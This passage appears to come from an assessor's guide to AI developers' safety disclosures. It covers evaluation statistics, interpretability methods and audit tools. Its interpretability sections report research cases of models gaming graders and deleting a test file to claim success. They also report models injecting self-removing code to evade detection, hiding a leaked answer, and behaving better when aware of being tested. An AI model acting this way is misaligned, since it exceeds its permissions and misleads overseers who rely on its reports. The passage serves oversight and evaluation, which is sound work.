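| EvalCards | General-purpose models | Metrics, languages and prompting | No fields for trials, human baselines or thresholds |
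| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Run settings and the origin of each score | Decisions without a public trace, such as pilot runs |

For biology evaluations, an assessor can use STREAM to examine the benchmark scores and the audit-card questions to examine their context. A buyer who mainly wants to compare ordinary abilities will find EvalCards more useful, because the format is short enough to fill in for every model they are considering.

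### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan) assessed thirteen companies on similar questions. It found that the companies reported many evaluations but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators assess a model before release.

No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This overlap, often called contamination, raises a model's score whether or not the model has the ability being tested. Outsiders can't measure the overlap without the training data, which is among the things companies disclose least about.

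Anthropic has since published more about contamination. Its Mythos Preview card has a section on the subject, with headings for the SWE-bench coding tests and two tests that use images. An appendix to the card gives the blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. Other benchmarks in the card, such as GPQA Diamond, have no heading in the contamination section. An assessor should therefore record contamination separately for each benchmark.

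The larger survey in Evaluation Cards, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, suggests that missing settings are almost universal. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers none.

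In the survey, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers could rarely compare independent figures. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps without any misreporting, but the gaps are still a good reason to distrust small leads in a table that combines scores from different sources.

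### What a small number of trials can show

If a developer reports no dangerous answers in 100 trials, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. For n trials without a failure, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

A 3% failure rate would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. The developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

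The trials must also be independent. If the developer runs each of ten prompts ten times, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, only ten of the trials are informative and the upper bound is 26%. So the trials entry needs both the number of prompts and the number of runs per prompt.

Comparing two models takes more data than most people expect. Say one model fails in 2 of 50 trials and another in 5 of 50. The observed rates are 4% and 10%, and a chart would show the second bar at more than twice the height of the first. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates compatible with a result. With an observed rate r in n trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

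(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 50 | 4% | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 5 failures in 50 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |

The simpler textbook formula, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), gives a lower bound of −1.4% for the first model, which is impossible for a failure rate. The Wilson interval avoids this, so it is a better choice for rare failures.

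The two intervals overlap heavily, but this doesn't prove that the models are equal, so a direct test of the difference is useful. If both models had the same true failure rate and produced seven failures between them, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur about 44% of the time, so this result can't rank them. The developer would need about 280 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 4% and 10%.

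The same caution applies to SecureBio's virology results. SecureBio scored GPT-6.2 Astra about three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared a checkpoint, ranged from about 59% to 62%. A gain as large as the spread within one model is weak evidence of progress. SecureBio's summary appropriately describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capabilities. The gap between 61% and the expert baseline of 21.6%, however, is far too large to be noise.

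### Biology tests from four developers

Biological risk is good for a side-by-side reading because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report on it. The table uses Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1, the release before the current one, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Google and DeepSeek columns rely on *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven companies' reports.

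| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as of July 2025 | R1, as of July 2025 |
| Threat | Known and novel weapons | High and Critical levels of biological capability | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None reported |
| Tests | Include long virology tasks and DNA design | Include Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and simulated laboratory work | Tests with numerical results, in moderate detail | None reported |
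| Baseline | Earlier models | Experts, in SecureBio's outside tests | Other models and some people | None reported |
| Threshold | 0.80 on the long virology tasks | Separate groups of tests for High and Critical | A level in the safety framework | None reported |

Only the disclosures in the first two columns are close enough in time to compare fairly. The other two columns show what those developers published in 2025 and shouldn't count against their newer models.

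Anthropic's virology entry is easy to use because the threshold, 0.80, is given alongside the scores, 0.81 and 0.87. A slightly stricter grader could have put the first score below the threshold, so the assessor should look for a confidence interval. The Future of Life Institute also listed long virology tasks among more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude 4 Opus in 2025, so an assessor can follow this kind of test over more than a year, after checking that the tasks and grading stayed the same. The checkpoint entry needs more care because some of the biological scores for Fable 5.1 came from an earlier version without refusal training.

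OpenAI groups its main biology tests by the level of capability they help it assess, so a reader can see which decision each group informs. The card also includes newer tests that are harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This avoids contamination, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the test.

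Twenty-one results is also a very small sample. If OpenAI marked each prediction only as right or wrong, a model with 14 correct answers would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from coin-flipping. Scoring the predicted probabilities would use more information, but results from the same academic may still resemble one another.

EUREKA-Bench has the model develop new methods in computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In Sequitur Research's laboratory test, the model modified the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. OpenAI or Sequitur describes each of these tests as exploratory. Unless the card ties them to a level in the safety framework, the assessor can enter "not applicable" under "threshold" and should give them little weight in the argument for release.

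Google reports its evaluations in more than one document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It is separate from the company's model cards, which are meant to hold only essential information. An assessor who reads only Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) might mistake its brevity for a lack of testing. The assessor should also look for a framework report and check which model that report covers.

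DeepSeek's column is empty because the institute found no chemical or biological evaluations for R1. The missing-information code for this is "not found". DeepSeek's reporting was thin in general. Staufer and colleagues gave the R1 report an average of 0.22 out of 2, the joint lowest of the 20 reports. A buyer considering a DeepSeek model would need to ask the company for results or commission a test.

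### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate results to publish. A model with a true failure rate of 10% has about an 11% chance of failing no more than twice in a run of 50 trials. If the developer makes five such runs and publishes only the best, the chance that the published run shows two or fewer failures rises to 45%. Readers can't detect this selection from the published run, so the number of runs belongs in the trials entry.

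At the extreme, a developer publishes no report. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert criticised it as meagre. Google said a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". According to Fortune, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it "a frontier model". Developers can thus limit what they report by how they define a model family or a frontier model. The assessor should check whether the product being compared falls within the definition, especially if it is a specialised version of a model, since further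 training can change a model's behaviour.

The easiest way to find dropped tests is to compare the contents pages of two successive cards. Sometimes the developer explains the change, as Anthropic did when it announced that it would drop a DNA-design test because its scoring was unreliable. A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates strong models. Both are good reasons to drop a test, but if one disappears without explanation just as the scores approach a threshold, it is worth asking the developer why. The explanation may also be in an unexpected section. The contents page of the Mythos Preview card lists MMMU-Pro, a test with images, under contamination but not under results, so the contamination section is the first place to look for a reason.

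Reviews by commentators are a poor substitute for this comparison. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through OpenAI's card at length but concentrates on what is new and important and tries to skip whatever looks as expected. A reviewer working this way could easily miss a test that the developer has dropped without saying so.

A test can also change while keeping its name. To check, the assessor can compare an older model's score in the new card with the score in that model's own card. If the two differ, the developer has changed the questions, the grading or the settings, or has corrected an error. Scores from before and after such a change don't belong on the same trend line. The Mythos Preview card makes this check easier by including a section on updated scores for previous models.

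When a test is revised, the best practice is to publish results on both the old and new versions. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. SecureBio ran GPT-6.2 Astra on both the original virology test and a revision that is harder to pass through shortcuts. The model got about 61% on each, which suggests that shortcuts hadn't inflated its original score by much.

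Results from another version of a model, or from another model, can be harder to spot. Some are mistakes. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because it came from Claude Opus 4.6, and it corrected figures in its June card for Claude Fable 5 that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anthropic listed both corrections in its change logs. Where a developer keeps no change log, the assessor can compare the current file with the saved copy and check that the text, figure labels and model identifier agree.

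SecureBio's screening test shows how much results can depend on the model version. The 2.1% refusal rate came from a variant that OpenAI replaced before release, so it doesn't describe the released model. But reporting only the later 100% would hide that OpenAI had learned of the fault from an outsider 18 days before launch. The assessor should record both figures, each with its date and variant.

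## Judging published interpretability work

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would with a customer, and test scores alone can't rule this out. Researchers can use interpretability methods to look for such recognition even when the model doesn't mention it. Assessors can judge this work without repeating it, but they need to know what each method measures, which model the researchers studied and whether the findings changed what the developer did.

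### What the methods measure

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has an activation, h, which is a list of numbers. The main methods in developers' documents either read or change these activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from h. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers can write pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, with only one of each pair mentioning a test. They then average the activations for each group and take the difference:

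v = (average h for the test prompts) − (average h for the other prompts)

The probe scores a new activation by how far it points in the direction of v. Probes take little compute to run, but a high score shows only that the information can be read from the activation. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up something incidental, such as the word "test".

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose the property in advance. It is a small network that rewrites h as a mixture of "features" from a large learned dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. It then rebuilds the activation from those features. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation, a common version of the training minimises

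‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many features. Researchers name each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. A label such as "strategic manipulation" therefore summarises only those passages, and the feature may also respond to other things. The dictionary can also lack a feature for a concept the model represents, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

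Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations can cause a behaviour. Researchers add a vector v to the activation h while the model is running, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the behaviour changes. If a "caution" vector makes the model ask permission more often and random vectors of the same size don't, that direction can influence the behaviour. The test doesn't show whether it does so in normal use, and a large α can reduce the output to nonsense.

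The newest of these methods turns activations into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" receives one activation and writes a description of it, in under 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The team, at Anthropic, trained the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and scored them by the fraction of variance explained:

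FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The team cautions that this training does not directly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. The readability comes largely from a preparatory stage, in which both halves of the autoencoder learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. The prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text, and the team accepts that this introduced unknown biases. In early runs without this stage, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction scores rose.

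The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Its descriptions often include false statements about the text. For example, when given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source the passage never mentions. The team found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. But the team could check only claims about the text. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so claims about them need other support.

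### How close the research is to the product

A developer can publish excellent research that has no bearing on the model a buyer is considering. This four-step scale rates research by how closely it relates to the product, not by its quality.

| Step | What the developer has documented | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research on another model | For a buyer of any newer Claude, an experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal |
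| 2 | Research on the model sold | A study of how Claude Opus 4.6 plans rhymes |
| 3 | Use in that model's pre-release assessment | An investigation of why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output |
| 4 | A documented effect on training or release | Anthropic's statement that it sometimes fixed training problems found by monitoring features in Claude Mythos Preview |

The step depends on the product being compared, so all the Opus 4.6 work is at step 1 for someone buying Fable 5.2. A step 4 entry needs a source for both the finding and its effect. The one in the table only just qualifies, because Anthropic mentions the fixes in half a sentence without listing them.

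### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release assessment of Opus 4.6, in part to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation that ended in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the first plausible clue, a mention of vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

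The team then examined five conversations, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the languages named in the descriptions. The eventual language appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data. This is the paper's most convincing result because the confirmation didn't depend on the autoencoder. It belongs at step 3, and would reach step 4 with a statement that Anthropic had removed the examples or retrained the model.

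In another test, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the team doubted that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output, supported this account, since an "ends in 91" feature had contributed more than an "ends in 92" feature.

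In its largest study, the team looked for unspoken evaluation awareness. It took transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each token. An AI grader marked a transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

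The grader marked more than 5% of transcripts as "aware" on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. For comparison, the grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated that 4% as the approximate noise level.

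The noise level is uncertain because it comes from only 50 transcripts. Its 95% interval reaches 13.5%, so a test result of 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary use. The one-in-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be labeled "aware" by mistake.

Two further experiments make the finding more credible. The team steered the model towards or away from representations of being tested, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six tests it tried. The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to seem more realistic, for instance by turning a formal chemistry question into a chatty request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small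 enough to be noise.

The method can also miss awareness that the model states explicitly. In one test, the model learned that the engineer planning to replace it was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model stated that this was a test more often than the autoencoder detected awareness. The autoencoder found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to the statement. The team therefore recommends using the measure to compare tests or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

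### Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined all of these methods on various early versions of the model, so the final version may behave differently.

During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and used sparse-autoencoder features to find concerning ones. It chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a transcript if a chosen feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction in which a character deceives someone. Staff read the most worrying groups.

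In one transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on and eventually found them. In another, a fault in the exercise left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

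This system is useful for finding cases but can't show how common they are. Even if nothing is wrong, each feature will flag about one in a hundred transcripts that resemble the reference set. Anthropic gave three examples but didn't report how many flagged transcripts turned out to matter.

In the steering experiments, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut each transcript just before that step, and repeatedly had the model continue from there. Steering with vectors for calm, pleasant emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for "cautious" and "perfectionist" personalities. The pleasant-emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones when the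 model was not being steered.

A feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect. In one session the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code, so it tried to extract them from another program's memory. When Anthropic amplified the feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for credentials less because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but because the model kept to ordinary methods. A reader who knew only that the feature was active during the search could easily have concluded that it caused the behaviour.

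In the two most troubling transcripts, the model appeared to hide what it had done. In one, it lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. The verbalizer described this as "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, the model came across the answer to its task through an overly broad search and submitted the leaked figure with a confidence interval wide enough not to look suspicious. No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. But the written record was already damning in both cases, because the model had called its first plan "sneaky" and had reasoned openly about how tight an interval would seem plausible. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version.

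For evaluation awareness, Anthropic first removed transcripts that mentioned testing to the model. It then applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. The share of the material with signs of awareness depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6% aware, mostly without stating it; another 9.4% ambiguous |
| One conversation | 28.7% with some unspoken awareness |
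| One full investigation, which may contain several conversations | More than half with some awareness |

The last figure may be inflated because some investigations ended with a "debrief" that discussed the test more openly. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work, the verbalizer flagged unspoken awareness in seven, or 0.3%. These turns are a much better control than the 50 transcripts in the Opus study, although Anthropic notes that real high-stakes conversations might produce more false alarms than coding. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

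Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. It suppressed three vectors related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, with random vectors as a control. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, and cooperation with people trying to misuse the model rose most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 on that measure. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Evaluation awareness had therefore made the test results look somewhat better than they should have, at least for the early version Anthropic studied.

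In one last case, two methods gave different results. The model had to fix five failing software tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. It never mentioned being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of tokens. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about grading affected what the model did.

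### The newest system cards

Anthropic has kept this kind of analysis in its later cards. In June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to pursue a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. The model again showed significant rates of evaluation awareness, and it didn't always state this awareness.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 uses a new measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

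An assessor shouldn't compare the 43% with any of the April figures for Mythos Preview, because those used a different scoring rule. The new rule is stricter because it counts awareness only when it affects a choice, but it leaves open whether the choices became safer or more dangerous. cheema found little or no estimate of this in the card, though Anthropic had published one for Mythos Preview from the experiment with suppressed vectors. If cheema is right, readers of the newer card learn more about how often awareness affects choices but less about how it changes them.

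OpenAI and Google DeepMind have put more emphasis on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that its system cards now include evaluations of how well a monitor can use this text. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the error had harmed monitoring. Google DeepMind's safety framework of April 2026 gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard it might add to high-risk internal uses.

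Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but a model can leave things out of it, as Mythos Preview apparently did with the grader. The assessor should therefore record evidence from each separately. For the current GPT and Gemini cards, the assessor should search for "activation", "probe", "white-box", "steering" and "autoencoder" as well as "chain of thought", and leave the entry open until the search is complete.

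### Comparing developers' output

The Future of Life Institute also counts each company's technical safety publications. These are its figures from January 2025 through May 2026, with other disclosures relevant to interpretability.

| Developer | Safety publications | Other relevant disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28 | Analyses of model internals in system cards |
| Google DeepMind | 16 | Two essays explaining a change in its interpretability strategy |
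| OpenAI | 14 | Chain-of-thought results in system cards; an account of how it monitors internal coding agents |
| Alibaba | 3 | Downloadable weights for its Qwen models |
| DeepSeek | 0 | Downloadable weights and intermediate training checkpoints |

The count is a poor measure of interpretability work. Besides interpretability, it covers dangerous-capability tests, methods for making models forget information and several other subjects, so a company could score well without publishing any interpretability research. It excludes model cards, so the analyses of Mythos Preview don't count toward Anthropic's total. The natural language autoencoder paper, which has twenty authors and experiments on several models, would count the same as a short paper on a toy model.

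The count is also misleading for companies that release weights. DeepSeek has no publications on the list, but anyone with enough computing power can run probes or train a sparse autoencoder on its models. With the intermediate checkpoints, they can also study how a behaviour developed during training. Outsiders can't do either with Claude. DeepSeek has explained less about its models than Anthropic has, but it has made them much easier for outsiders to study.

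Google DeepMind's change of strategy is important for judging the field, though a count of papers would hardly show it. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it was moving away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. It would pursue more practical work and measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete problems that stand in for the ones researchers ultimately care about. The team cited successes, such as drawing out a model's secret goals, but said they came from a very incomplete understanding of the models.

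### Testing a claim

An assessor comparing developers should pick out the few interpretability claims that support a conclusion about safety, and ask the same questions about each.

*Does the method beat a simple alternative?* The best-known negative results on sparse autoencoders come from testing this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes. The sparse-autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of simple methods gave no consistent advantage. The features also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. The paper doesn't rule out other uses.

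That later paper also compares tools, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. AI agents investigated the model with different sets of tools. Those with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any set-up. But when agents could search only the early training text, this simple method led them to the invented documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit. The team had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence.

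An even simpler alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a model might answer dishonestly, or notice clues in hindsight that it had missed at the time. Both points are fair, but an assessor would still want to see the two methods compared.

*Did researchers intervene?* In the rhyme study, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The team edited the autoencoder's description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd, but it is still better evidence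 of planning than the description alone.

*How often does the method raise a false alarm?* The developer should measure this rate on material like its real traffic, report the number of transcripts, and use the same unit for the control as for the test.

*Has anyone else repeated it?* Outsiders can't repeat the Claude studies without access to Claude's activations, though Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for open models. Another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar method, which suggests the basic idea is sound but doesn't confirm the findings about Claude. Even developers can struggle to repeat their own results. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave an even number when asked for an odd one because its instructions offered a reward for even numbers. The result depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur through the public interface.

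Researchers can also repeat a study within one paper. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines activations so large that they interfere with sparse autoencoders. For each model, it compares five standard autoencoders with five modified ones, each trained from a different random starting point, and includes randomly chosen features as a baseline. If a developer reports results from a single autoencoder, readers can't tell whether another training run would have produced the same features.

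*Does the developer report failures?* The natural language autoencoder paper does well here. The team disclosed that an autoencoder trained on an earlier layer revealed the hidden goal but one trained on a later layer did not, and that they couldn't explain a spike in the results halfway through training. They also reported that reading even a single transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so researchers have to choose which parts of a long session to examine and may choose wrongly.

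### "Detection is not prevention"

Some critics think that developers rely too much on interpretability, however good the research is. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index argued that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main technical safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer added that interpretability can be expected to catch most problems but not all, and that a focus on a model's internals leaves out the setting in which people use the model. The institute recommended that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection.

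Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, take nearly the opposite view. They want developers to make interpretability a design principle, because a model can give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons and methods that look only at outputs may never reveal this. All three list an affiliation with AryaXAI, a company whose tracing method the paper praises, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories about a model that fail under testing, and describe a case in which a model based its decisions on race while a popular explanation tool attributed them to age.

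The reviewer is right to doubt interpretability as a main strategy. The model had already emptied files by the time Anthropic's monitoring detected it, and most of the harms chatbots have caused people so far could have been noticed without a probe. But detection often has to come before prevention. Anthropic could not have looked for the mistranslated training examples without first suspecting that they existed, and the autoencoder prompted that suspicion. The experiment with suppressed vectors also gave readers a reason to discount the behavioural test scores slightly, which they could not have got from the scores alone.

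Interpretability is one source of evidence among several, and it is better at raising concerns than at settling them. If two methods find signs of deception and an intervention confirms them, the developer has something to investigate. If the methods find nothing, the model may be honest, the dictionary may lack the right feature, or the verbalizer may have been applied to the wrong tokens. "Our probes found no deception" is therefore little reassurance unless the developer reports how often those probes catch deception that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

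## Checking which audit tools and access outsiders can use

An outsider who doubts a developer's account of its own probes can sometimes examine the model directly. Companies, governments and nonprofits release free audit tools for this purpose, but many don't work on the models that companies sell. The assessor should therefore check whether each tool runs on the product being compared or only on a smaller or older open model. This depends mostly on the access the tool requires. Outsiders can test Claude Fable 5.2 with a tool that sends prompts and reads replies, but not with one that reads activations, because that requires the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't release.

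### Tools that test behaviour

Petri is the broadest of these tools. The tester gives it a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation. An auditor model invents the details and plays the user, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, such as unprompted flattery. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would see the results as neutral.

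Petri searches widely for bad behaviour, while Bloom, also from Anthropic, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom generates many scenarios around the behaviour, runs them and reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on ten versions of Claude, each instructed to show an odd trait. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth trait was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

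The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave scores that correlated at 0.86 with human scores, but on only 40 transcripts, and the team had refined the judge's instructions using the failures of that model and one other. Results also depend on which model runs the conversations. For one trait, conversations run by GPT-5 showed a gap of about one point between the altered and ordinary models, while those run by other models showed a gap of about six. A Bloom result is therefore hard to interpret without the configuration file that produced it.

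Petri runs on Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, so it is the natural choice for reproducing a published score, though the assessor still needs the developer's prompts and settings. It works with models on the main commercial clouds and on the user's own machines.

### Tools that look inside a model

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders (small networks that imitate part of a layer using readable features). It covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat-tuned versions. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. It doesn't work on Gemini, the model Google sells, so for a Gemini buyer it belongs at step 1 of the scale for interpretability research.

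Circuit tracing has the same limit. The public software, circuit-tracer, graphs the features that lead from a prompt to an answer and lets the user change a feature to see whether the answer changes. Researchers first used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring such features. But the software needs a model's weights and matching transcoders, so outsiders can't use it on Claude. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists transcoders for Gemma, a small Llama model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 20B. Beginners can try the method on Neuronpedia without installing anything.

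Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are also available only for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a web page for trying them.

OpenAI has taken a different approach, training small models to be easier to understand from the start. Most of the weights in these models are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) comes with the models, the circuits found in them and a viewer. One of the researchers wrote in a forum post that the expense makes it unlikely anyone will ever train frontier models this way. The release is valuable for research but gives a buyer almost no information about GPT-6.2 Astra.

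DeepSeek and Alibaba contribute by releasing models that others build tools for. Chinese academics also make tools. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a circuit tracer from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University. The tracer covers attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens in a model.

These tools can't show an outsider what data a model learned from. Anthropic needed its training data to confirm why Opus 4.6 kept switching languages, so an outsider with the same autoencoder could only have suspected the cause. The assessor should therefore record whether the developer offers access to the training data, or at least a way to search it.

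| Tool | Models it works on | Licence | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Commercial and open | MIT | 3.0.9, by the end of May 2026 |
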